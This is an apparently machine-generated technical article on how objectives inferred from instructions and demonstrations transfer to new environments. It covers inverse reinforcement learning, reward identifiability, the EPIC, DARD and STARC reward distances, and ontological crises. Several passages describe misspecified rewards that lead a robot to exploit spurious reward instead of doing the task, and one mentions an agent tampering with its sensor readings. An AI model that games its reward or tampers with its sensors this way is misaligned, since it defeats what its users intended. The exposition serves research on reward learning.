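# Transfer of Objectives Inferred from Instructions to New Environments and Task Variants

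## Instructions, objectives and environments

Objective transfer is the use of an objective inferred in one environment to choose actions in another. The objective often starts as an instruction from a person to a robot or a software agent. The system infers from the words what it should achieve and stores the result, perhaps as numerical weights, a logical formula or a program. Later somebody moves the furniture, the floor gets wet, or the robot starts operating in a different building. The stored objective may then no longer match what the speaker meant, even though it has not changed.

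Most research on the problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design in which one module turns the instruction into a reward and a planner or learner then finds behaviour that earns it. The step that produces the reward is fragile. According to *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), rewards that robots learn from people's demonstrations rarely generalise to new scenarios. In the paper's example, a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may conclude that it should avoid laptops, when the person wants liquids kept away from anything that water would damage.

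The intended objective is what the speaker meant. In experiments, researchers fix it in advance, hide it from the system and score behaviour against it, which isn't possible in a household.

### Environments, rewards and policies

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of robots that act on language, define it by five items, (S, A, P, R, γ):

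- S is the set of states, such as every combination of robot position and mug position.
- A is the set of actions, such as a step forward or a turn.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the dynamics: the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward function, which gives a number for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

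"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. S, A and P describe the environment, and R specifies the objective.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

J(π) = E( R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … )

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible J. It depends on both the reward and the dynamics, so a change in either can change which policy is optimal.

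### One instruction in three forms

For example, a robot learns the instruction "Put the mug in the kitchen and keep off the rug" in a flat with one mug and one rug, which happens to be blue. The robot starts in the study with the mug in its gripper. It can reach the kitchen in six steps, three of them on the rug, or in ten steps by going round the rug.

The first way to write the objective uses two reward features, each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise:

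R(s) = 10 × (mug in kitchen) − 1 × (on rug)

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper on learning from demonstrations, models an expert this way, as someone maximising a linear combination of known features. Suppose the task ends on delivery and γ is 0.95. The edge route then has a discounted reward of 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or 5.99. The route over the rug delivers sooner, for a reward of 7.35, but discounted penalties of 2.57 reduce its total to 4.78, so the robot takes the edge route.

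The second form is a temporal-logic formula:

F(mug in kitchen) ∧ G ¬(on rug)

F means "at some point" and G means "at every point", so the formula means that the mug is in the kitchen at some point and the robot is never on the rug. Yao and colleagues note that early work on language for robots favoured such formulas because they allow formal verification. However, people find them hard and slow to write.

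The third form is a program that reads the states visited and returns a verdict:

```
def goal_met(visited):
    mug, rug = find("mug"), find("rug")
    touched = any(robot_on(rug, s) for s in visited)
    return room_of(mug, visited[-1]) == "kitchen" and not touched
```

All three forms favour the edge route in the first flat, but they are different objectives. The weights trade crossing the rug against extra steps, so a detour of 14 steps is better than crossing it and a detour of 15 steps is not. The formula allows no such trade, and if every route crosses the rug, no route satisfies it. The program is just as strict about the rug but checks where the mug ends up, whereas the formula is satisfied even if the robot carries the mug through the kitchen and out again. This difference between the program and the formula does not show in a flat where the task stops at delivery.

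Translation between the forms is not always possible either. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (2021)* examines three kinds of task and, for each, finds pairs of environment and task that no Markov reward function can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given pair and return one if it does. Since the results concern pairs, an objective that a reward can express faithfully in one environment could have no such reward in another.

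### An instruction as evidence

The robot in the flat has to get from a sentence to one of these objectives, and the sentence leaves a good deal open. One way to handle this is to treat the instruction as evidence about what the speaker wants and apply Bayes' rule:

P(objective | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | objective) × P(objective)

The last factor, the prior, says how plausible an objective was before anybody spoke. The factor before it, the likelihood, says how probable these words are from a speaker who has that objective. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, is the posterior. The designer also has to choose a hypothesis space, the set of objectives that compete. Here is the calculation for the second half of the instruction, with invented numbers:

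| What the robot should keep off | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rug | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Any textile on the floor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Anything blue | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Under all three readings, the robot goes round the edge in the first flat. The readings differ on whether it may cross a blue bath mat. The second and third, which have a combined probability of 0.32, forbid it. A system that keeps the whole posterior can take a short detour to be safe, while one that stores only the most likely reading crosses the mat. A reading outside the hypothesis space, such as "keep off the rug while it is drying", has probability zero, however clearly the speaker hints at it.

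The likelihood of an instruction also depends on the setting. In a flat with one mug, "the mug" is enough to identify it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) models this by conditioning the likelihood on the options available to the speaker, using flight booking as the test case. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have asked for "the expensive flight" if price had been the reason for choosing it, so the wording gives evidence about the reward beyond the choice of flight.

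Lin and colleagues had pairs of paid workers play a flight-booking game in which one player held a hidden reward with eight feature weights. They then tested how often the inferred weights picked the right flight from new sets of three. Their full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Versions that used only the flight referred to or only the wording were right 52.8% and 57.8% of the time, respectively. A system given three of the eight weights exactly and no information about the rest would score 60.2%. So an objective inferred from a few sentences carries over to new options, but much of it is missing.

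Speakers may also have little reason to explain their instructions. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use "instruction" more narrowly, for an utterance that names one action, and compare it with a description, which gives the value of a feature. In their simulations, a helpful speaker did best with instructions when the listener would act once under supervision, and with descriptions when the listener would face many later choices alone. If people talk this way, someone thinking of one errand in one flat will not explain why the robot should not step on the rug, which the robot would need to know in the next flat.

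In working systems the hypothesis space tends to be small or highly structured. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal as a set of acceptable end states, gives every goal the same prior, and uses a language model to score how likely an instruction is given a plan for reaching the goal. One of its test domains has four possible goals. A set of end states can represent "mug in kitchen" but not the route taken, so "keep off the rug" would have to be added as a penalty on actions, which the framework allows. *Language and Experience* (2025) searches over programs that specify both the dynamics and the reward, and also uses a language model to model the speaker. The paper concedes that the language model does not accurately represent human speakers. The method needs only the relative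 likelihoods, though an error that favours one objective over another would still distort the result.

### Learning from demonstrations

Instructions often come with one or more demonstrations. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is difficult because infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy (2026)* points out. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal.

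Real people are not perfectly optimal, so most methods assume something softer: better trajectories are exponentially more likely. (A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions.) In symbols, for weights w and a trajectory τ with total reward R_w(τ),

P(τ | w) = exp(R_w(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(R_w) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the dynamics are random, *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference (2025)* multiplies in the probability of the transitions as well. This is the maximum-entropy model. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning (2026)* explains the name: among all distributions that match the expert's average feature counts, the model picks the most random one. Fitting it means adjusting the weights until the model's expected feature counts equal those in the demonstrations.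 A closely related version, maximum causal entropy, was the most popular formulation of the field when Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

If the flat had only the two routes and a person demonstrated the one round the edge, a model with a rug weight of 0 would give that choice a probability of 0.20, because the other route is quicker. With a weight of −1 the probability is 0.77, and with −5 it is above 0.99. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the rug matters, but weaker evidence of how much, since a larger penalty always fits better and only a prior or further demonstrations can limit it. Putting the weight of −1 on "on something blue" instead gives exactly the same probability of 0.77, because the rug is the only blue thing on the floor. More demonstrations in the same flat therefore cannot show which of the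 two features the person is avoiding.

Instructions and demonstrations can each resolve some of the other's ambiguity. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) keeps the exponential model but lets the reward depend on the instruction too. In its example, a robot arm carries a mug past a person and a laptop. The demonstration alone is consistent with wanting to stay near the person, avoid the laptop, or both, and the instruction "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid. Together, they indicate that the robot should avoid the laptop.

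### Why objectives might outlast policies

The alternative is to learn a policy directly from instructions and demonstrated actions, without inferring an objective. A long-standing argument against this is that a reward function defines a task better than a policy does. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

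The policy for the flat is in effect a list of turns that fits one floor plan. If a builder moves the kitchen door, the policy takes the robot into a wall, but the objective still applies and the robot can compute a new route for it, a step known as re-optimisation. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, make the same argument with the instruction "go to the fruit bowl". A detector for fruit bowls would serve as a reward in any house, while a policy must produce a different plan for each one. A policy that takes in language must also interpret the words and handle the physical world at once, so it fails if either skill does not generalise. Fu and colleagues grant that policies have the advantage of avoiding re-optimisation, which takes time and trial and error and is impractical or unsafe in some places.

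This argument assumes that the system has the right reward, but Ng and Russell's first result describes a set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Rewards in that set can have different optimal policies in another environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a learned reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies once the dynamics change. Even an objective of the right form can produce unexpected behaviour. If moving the door lengthens the rug-free route to 20 steps and leaves the other at six, the weights above send the robot across the rug. Whether that is a failure depends on whether "keep off" stated a preference or a prohibition, which nobody had a reason to ask in the first flat.

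### Five changes to the flat

The moved door is one of five changes that test the mug instruction.

| Change | What is different | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A moved door | The layout, and so the length of each route | How much of a detour the rug is worth |
| A slippery floor | The dynamics: a step can carry the robot sideways | Whether a small risk of touching the rug is acceptable |
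| A second mug | The objects | Which mug the speaker meant |
| A blue bath mat | The objects, with the rug's colour on something else | Whether the robot learned "rug" or "blue" |
| A building with no kitchen | The places: no state has the mug in a kitchen | Whether the instruction still asks for anything |

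## What it means for an objective to stay the same

Whether the robot still has the same objective after somebody moves a door or buys a second mug depends on what one compares. There are at least four candidates:

- Same expression: the robot uses the formula, weights or code that it used before.
- Same optimal policy: in the new environment, the stored objective and the intended one have the same best policies.
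- Same ranking: in the new environment, the stored and intended objectives agree about every pair of policies, including bad ones.
- Same verdict: the speaker sees what the robot did there and accepts it as what the instruction meant.

Two objectives with the same ranking have the same best policy, but two objectives with the same best policy can have different rankings. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system learns the order A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, if the speaker wants the mug in the kitchen, would settle for the dining room if there were no kitchen, and wants it anywhere but the bathroom, a robot that ranks the bathroom second will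 still act correctly in every flat with a kitchen.

The expression can also change a lot without affecting the ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The simplest is multiplying by a positive number. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is higher near the kitchen, the robot gains reward for approaching and loses it for retreating, and over a whole run the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state. Successor redistribution changes the rewards of the possible next states but keeps their average under the dynamics the same. Because that average depends on the dynamics, two rewards can rank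 policies alike on a dry floor and differently on a slippery one.

### A second mug, a rolled-up rug and no kitchen

When two mugs are present, F(mug in kitchen) has at least three readings. Let m₁ be the mug in the gripper when the speaker gave the instruction.

- This mug: F(m₁ in kitchen)
- Any mug: F(some mug in kitchen)
- All mugs: F(every mug in kitchen)

If the second mug is already in the kitchen sink, the "any" reading is true before the robot moves, so the robot can stay in the study. If the second mug is on the study desk, the "this" and "any" readings require one delivery, while "all" requires two. The program doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because `find("mug")` returns whichever mug the code lists first. The expression is the same throughout, but the optimal policy depends on a choice of reading that nobody had to make in the first flat. Most speakers who can see the gripper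 probably mean the mug in it, but the formula does not include that information.

Suppose somebody rolls up the rug and leaves it in a corner. If the robot stored "on rug" as contact with an object, the six-step route is now worth 7.35 and the route around the edge 5.99, so the robot goes straight across. If it stored "on rug" as a patch of floor, it still goes around. A speaker who wanted to protect the rug would accept either route, since the mug arrives and the rug stays clean, but one who wanted quiet above a neighbour's bedroom would accept only the detour. So an objective can count as the same even when the optimal policy differs, and whether it does can depend on a reason that the instruction left out.

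In a building with no kitchen, the formula is false for every run, so all policies are equally optimal. The weighted reward reduces to −1 × (on rug), so no policy scores higher than standing still in the study. It ranks policies there exactly as an objective with no term for mugs would. If the intended objective also gives credit only for a mug in a kitchen, a robot that does nothing passes the tests of expression, optimal policy and ranking. The speaker would hardly call that success, and might have preferred that the robot take the mug to the pantry or send a message.

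The user cares about the verdict, but nobody can compute it in advance. The hidden objective in an experiment, by contrast, is defined for every state, including cases a real speaker never considered.

### Four explanations for one detour

Suppose the robot goes round the blue bath mat in a new flat, and the speaker, who is in a hurry, objects. Any of several faults could have made the robot avoid the mat.

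| What went wrong | In this case | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred objective | The robot stored "on something blue" | The detour remains when a person labels every object correctly and a planner checks every route |
| The grounding | It stored "on rug", but its detector labels the mat a rug | The detour disappears when a person supplies the labels |
| The policy | The objective and labels are right, but the planner missed the direct route | The direct route scores higher under the robot's own stored objective |
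| The instruction | "Rug" had no settled meaning for bath mats | People who hear the same sentence in the first flat disagree about the mat |

The policy is the easiest to check because an engineer can do it without the speaker, by scoring both routes with the stored objective and the robot's own labels. If the detour does score higher, the engineer can then use hand labels to check whether the detector is at fault. Wrongly grounded symbols do occur in practice with temporal-logic formulas. The hand-label check may not be possible when one network computes the reward directly from camera images, because there is no separate "rug" label to replace.

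It is harder to tell whether a system has the wrong objective or the instruction never settled the new case. Asking the speaker helps, but they may decide on the spot rather than report what the words meant when they gave the instruction. An answer written down before the move to the new environment would be better evidence, as would agreement among several people. A benchmark with a hidden objective can't show this kind of failure, because its designer has already decided how the instruction applies to cases such as the bath mats.

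### Translating an objective into a new model of the world

An agent may also discover that its model of the world was wrong and that the states its objective was defined over don't exist. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of its environment. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, so the old objective has nothing to apply to.

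One way to avoid the problem is to define the objective over sensor readings, which don't depend on the agent's model of the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and an agent could tamper with the readings that represent those changes.

He proposes building a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. If U gives the utility of each old state, a new state s has utility U(φ(s)). The map can be uncertain. φ then gives each old state a probability, and the utility of s is the probability-weighted average of the old states' utilities. The choice of φ must not depend on the names of the states, and if the two models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly.

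To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. In symbols, the maps should minimise

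Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the models exchanged

Here Tˣ holds the transition probabilities for action x, A holds the probabilities of sensor readings, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tries this on a corridor that the agent believes has four squares and then finds to have five. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. The best of ten searches from random starting points gave approximately this map:

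| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, evenly | 3 | 4 |

A utility of 1 on old square 4 becomes a utility of 1 on new square 5, which agrees with intuition. If the goal had been old square 2, new squares 2 and 3 would have utilities of 1 and about 0.5. The fit is imperfect in the middle. A step right from new square 3 leads to square 4, but mapping it to the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for square 5 and 0.14 for staying on square 3.

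The main objection is that several maps can fit. De Blanc's searches ended in several local optima, and he allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. In a smaller case, two maps fit equally well. Suppose a robot holds one of two mugs that look identical to its camera, and can keep it or swap it for the other. The old model has the states "speaker's mug" and "other mug", and the goal is to hold the speaker's. The new model has states x and y, with the same two actions and the same camera image.

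Either x or y can then be matched to "speaker's mug" with a perfect fit. In state x, the robot should keep the mug under one map and swap it under the other. More experience of keeping, swapping and looking cannot show which map is right, because the pattern is the same either way, so somebody would have to point at a mug. The criterion measures how well the models predict each other, not whether the translation preserves what the speaker cared about.

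De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point for work on the question. It applies only to finite models with unchanged sensors and actions, and it requires too much computation for large ones.

### Re-optimising and scoring

The usual way to measure transfer is to re-optimise the stored reward in the new environment and score the resulting policy with the hidden objective. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It measures the loss directly, but a low score can come from a bad reward or from a learning algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. A high score applies only to the environment tested. In one of their small grid worlds, two rewards have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal policies differ, because one of them takes a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

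Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment shows why re-optimisation matters. The agent has to get round a wall to a goal, and the wall is in a different position in the test maze. An adversarial method learned a reward and a policy together. That policy scored −5.43 in the training maze, close to the −5.19 scored by policies trained on the true reward, which suggested that the learned reward was good. But new policies trained on the learned reward averaged −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 with the wall moved. A reward learned from comparisons between trajectories did far better, at −5.57 and −5.04. The policy produced during reward learning is therefore poor evidence of the reward's quality.

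### Distances between rewards

A reward distance compares two reward functions without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which has two steps. To remove potential shaping, it replaces R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The averages cancel whatever a potential added at s and s′. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

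D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for rewards that match up to shaping and scale and 1 for exact opposites.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if rewards depend only on the state that the agent enters, D can be calculated from just the ordinary correlation between the rewards. This makes it easy to compare "on rug" with "on something blue". Suppose there are 20 equally likely squares: one delivery square, three of blue rug, two of blue bath mat and 14 of bare floor. The delivery square gives a reward of 10, and each square that the robot should avoid gives a reward of −1.

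| Squares covered | Distance between "rug" and "blue" |
|---|---|
| All except the bath mat | 0 |
| All 20 | 0.07 |
| All except the delivery square | 0.37 |

The rewards stay the same from row to row. A disagreement about the mat has little effect on the correlation when the delivery bonus is present, because the bonus dominates it.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss even under dynamics that nobody has tested. The loss from optimising R_B instead of R_A, measured by R_A, is at most

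16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

K is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes, and no finite K exists if the distribution omits one of those transitions. The guarantee is too loose to show that the real loss is tiny, although it may well be. For all 20 squares and a γ of 0.95, even the smallest possible K gives a limit of about 48, while returns in this flat cannot differ by more than 30.

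Coverage can also fail badly in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one except near a "mirage" state, which gives more reward than the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when computed on transitions from an expert, who never went near the mirage, and 0.397 when computed on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on the mirage reward scored about −30.

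Broad coverage is also a problem for learned rewards. EPIC pairs states at random, so it needs the reward of transitions that can't happen, and a learned reward is likely to be arbitrary there. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. It proposes DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of the dynamics. In a robot-arm simulation, policies trained on a reward fitted to labels scored 82.3, and policies trained on a reward learned from preferences scored 32.8. With coverage from random actions, EPIC put the preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the label-fitted reward), whereas DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 against 0.050). DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after deployment,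 which isn't true if the floor becomes slippery.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) remove successor redistribution as well as shaping and scale in *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike in the given environment. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns there. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can be positive for rewards that rank policies alike under any dynamics. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates are rougher in larger environments. In another simulated arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, though this was still smaller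 than the distances between the other pairs.

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What the best possible result means |
|---|---|---|
| Re-optimise and score | One environment and one learning algorithm | The trained policy did well there |
| EPIC | States, actions, discount and coverage | No loss from optimising either reward, under any dynamics that the coverage allows for |
| DARD | States, actions, discount, coverage and a model of the dynamics | The adjusted rewards correlate perfectly on the covered transitions |
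| STARC | One environment, including its dynamics and discount | The rewards rank all policies alike there |

A learned reward can have a STARC distance of zero from the intended one in the first flat and still lead to a large loss in the next. Suppose the two rewards match on every transition that can happen on a dry floor, but the learned one gives +10 instead of −1 when the robot slides sideways from the edge onto the rug. Slides have probability zero on a dry floor, so the distance is zero. When the floor is wet from mopping, each step along the edge has a 10% chance of a slide, so the average reward for such a step is −0.1 under the intended reward and +1 under the learned one. Under the learned reward, a robot earns more than 17 after discounting if it paces the edge forever, stepping back after each slide, and at most 10 if it delivers the mug.

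Skalse and colleagues suggest computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work. That would reveal the error here, provided somebody can sample the wet floor before the robot has to cross it.

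## What the evidence leaves undetermined when the dynamics change

Demonstrations on a dry floor cannot rule out a reward of +10 for sliding onto the rug, however contrived it looks, because slides never happen there. The problem also affects events that happen all the time in training, because behaviour in one environment depends on the average reward that follows each action, and a change in the dynamics changes those averages.

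### Two changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to it, for some function Φ of the state that is 0 wherever the task ends. Successor redistribution replaces R with any reward R₂ that has the same average over next states:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), for every s and a

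The sums run over s′. Transitions with probability zero drop out, so their rewards can take any value.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data in one environment. For demonstrations, they consider two models of a noisily rational person, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality. In the Boltzmann model, the person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. Under both models, the person's complete policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

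The reason is easiest to see in the Boltzmann model. Q depends on the rewards of the possible next states only through their average, so redistributing reward among those states without changing the average doesn't change Q. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in s, which doesn't change the probability of choosing each one. If two actions have Q-values of 3 and 2 and β is 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time. If Φ(s) is 20, the values become −17 and −18, and the probability is still 73%. A person who never makes mistakes reveals even less, because always taking the better action doesn't show how much better it is.

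Shaping and successor redistribution both preserve the ranking of all policies in the training environment, so neither matters there. Shaping also preserves the ranking under new dynamics if γ stays the same and the reward can depend on the next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given start the same way exactly when they differ by shaping and a positive scale. Successor redistribution is not guaranteed to preserve the ranking when the dynamics change.

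### A gamble with an average of zero

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that leads to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each. Here are three candidates for what the person thinks of A and B, with the value of the gamble under different odds:

| Rewards for A and B | Odds 0.5 and 0.5 (training) | Odds 0.6 and 0.4 | Odds 0.501 and 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
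| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and −10 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 and −1,000 | 0 | 200 | 2 |

With a β of 1, the person takes the gamble 27% of the time in training under all three rewards, so even a million demonstrations would not favour one reward over another. At odds of 0.6 and 0.4, the gamble is worth 2 under the second reward, which is more than the safe action. The third reward's stakes are 100 times as high, so a shift of 0.001 in the probabilities is enough to make the gamble better. With stakes of x and −x, a shift of δ makes the gamble worth 2δx, so for any shift, however small, some stakes are large enough to reverse the choice.

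Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the dynamics change for some state and action, successor redistribution can give that action in that state any average reward in the new environment. The proof solves two linear equations, one that keeps the old average fixed and one that sets the new average to the chosen number. A solution exists because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. In the gamble, rewards of 5L and −5L make the new average L.

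The error can also occur when a robot trains on a slippery floor and then works on a dry one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a grid example in which a step right lands directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. One reward could give +1 for any landing to the right and −1 for any landing to the left. Another could give −1 for landing directly right and +2 for each diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a step up or down. When the floor dries and every step lands where intended, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

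### No guarantee after any change

Four theorems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* make this precise. Theorems 52 and 53 apply to any model of behaviour that successor redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes both noisily rational models and perfect optimality. Theorem 52 shows that for any new dynamics, some pair of rewards produces the same behaviour in training but has different optimal policies afterwards. Theorem 53 shows that, whatever behaviour the demonstrator shows, the STARC distance between such rewards in the new environment can be 1, the largest possible, even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state.

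Theorems 54 and 55 give the equivalent results for a change of discount, where the ambiguity comes from potential shaping. They exclude only trivial dynamics, in which all actions in a state lead to the same distribution of next states, so an agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

An engineer who moves the robot to a larger building could well raise the discount factor γ so that distant deliveries still count. Suppose that in the first flat, where γ is 0.95, the robot can go from the study to the kitchen directly or through a hall. Shaping with a Φ of −100 in the hall adds −95 for entering it and +100 for leaving. The +100 arrives a step later, so its discounted value is 95 and the two cancel. If γ rises to 0.99 and these rewards stay the same, the discounted value becomes 99, and going through the hall is worth 4 more than it should be. With a Φ of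 −1,000, the excess would be 40.

The robot can go wrong even in the training environment if its model of the dynamics there is inaccurate. Suppose the person knows that the gamble has even odds and values it at 0, while the robot believes the odds are 0.6 and 0.4. Rewards of 10 and −15 then fit what the robot sees, but at the real odds they make the gamble worth −2.5. Larger rewards in the same ratio would also fit. The paper proves that a learner with the wrong dynamics has no guarantee of finding the right optimal policies in any environment.

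### How much a prior helps

These are worst-case results, and a reward of 1,000 for A and −1,000 for B is an unusual preference that a prior can make improbable. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.99 that the rewards for A and B are (0, 0) and 0.01 that they are (10, −10). If the gamble leads to A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, it is worth 0.02 on average, so the robot takes the safe action. This is the right choice if the person doesn't care about A and B. If the person does care, more training demonstrations won't correct the robot's mistake, because both rewards give each demonstration the same probability and Bayes' rule therefore leaves the prior unchanged.

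*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sketches when a prior would be enough. If the true reward is probably simple, or zero almost everywhere, a learner that favours such rewards will probably end up close to the true reward, as long as the data can distinguish the simple rewards from one another.

That condition can fail for ordinary preferences. Suppose a polished floor makes the robot drift left or right with equal probability, and there is a rug on the right. One person assigns a reward of −2 to touching the rug and 0 to drifting left. Another dislikes the noise the wheels make on that floor and assigns −1 to the step whichever way the robot drifts. Both reward functions are simple, and both give the step an expected reward of −1. If new wheels reduce the chance of drifting right to 0.1, the expected reward becomes −0.2 for the first person but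 stays at −1 for the second. A prior against extreme rewards is easy to justify, but it cannot settle which of these two reward functions is correct.

### Narrower classes of reward

Successor redistribution needs a reward that depends on the next state, so a designer can rule it out by allowing only rewards of the form R(s, a). Skalse and colleagues point out that this assumes the person's real reward doesn't depend on the next state either. The restriction also still allows some reward shaping. In a deterministic environment it allows all reward shaping, because the robot's current state and action already determine its next state.

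This leftover shaping is more dangerous than the original kind. With a reward on states and actions, the learner can add γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where E averages over next states under the training dynamics. When the dynamics change, the added term keeps the old average, so the potentials no longer cancel in the expected return.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) selects among rewards of this kind by normalisation. The designer chooses an anchor policy and fixes the average reward it earns in each state. A simple version gives one action, such as standing still, a reward of 0 in every state. Transfer is then a statistical problem of estimating the normalised reward from demonstrations in the source environment and finding a good policy for it in the target environment.

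The obvious method solves the equations for the source environment first and then those for the target, so any error in the first step carries into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve both sets of equations together. Small errors in the source estimate then have no first-order effect on the target estimate; only their squares and products matter. They report that experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with the theory. With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, so the joint method reduces noise but does not resolve the ambiguity. The guarantees apply to the normalised reward, and the designer has to supply the normalisation.

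A normalisation that looks harmless can be wrong. In the flat, standing still on the rug has a reward of −1, but the normalisation requires it to be 0. The learned reward therefore has to include a Φ of −20 on the rug, which is −1 / (1 − 0.95). The robot then gets −19 for stepping onto the rug, 0 for standing there and 19 for stepping off. On a dry floor, this leads to the same behaviour as a reward of −1 per step on the rug. But suppose the rug gets slippery and half of all attempts to leave it fail. The robot still gets 19 for a failed attempt, because the reward depends on the action and not on where the robot lands. A robot beside the rug can then expect about 109 from repeatedly stepping on and trying to leave, compared with at most 10 for delivering the mug.

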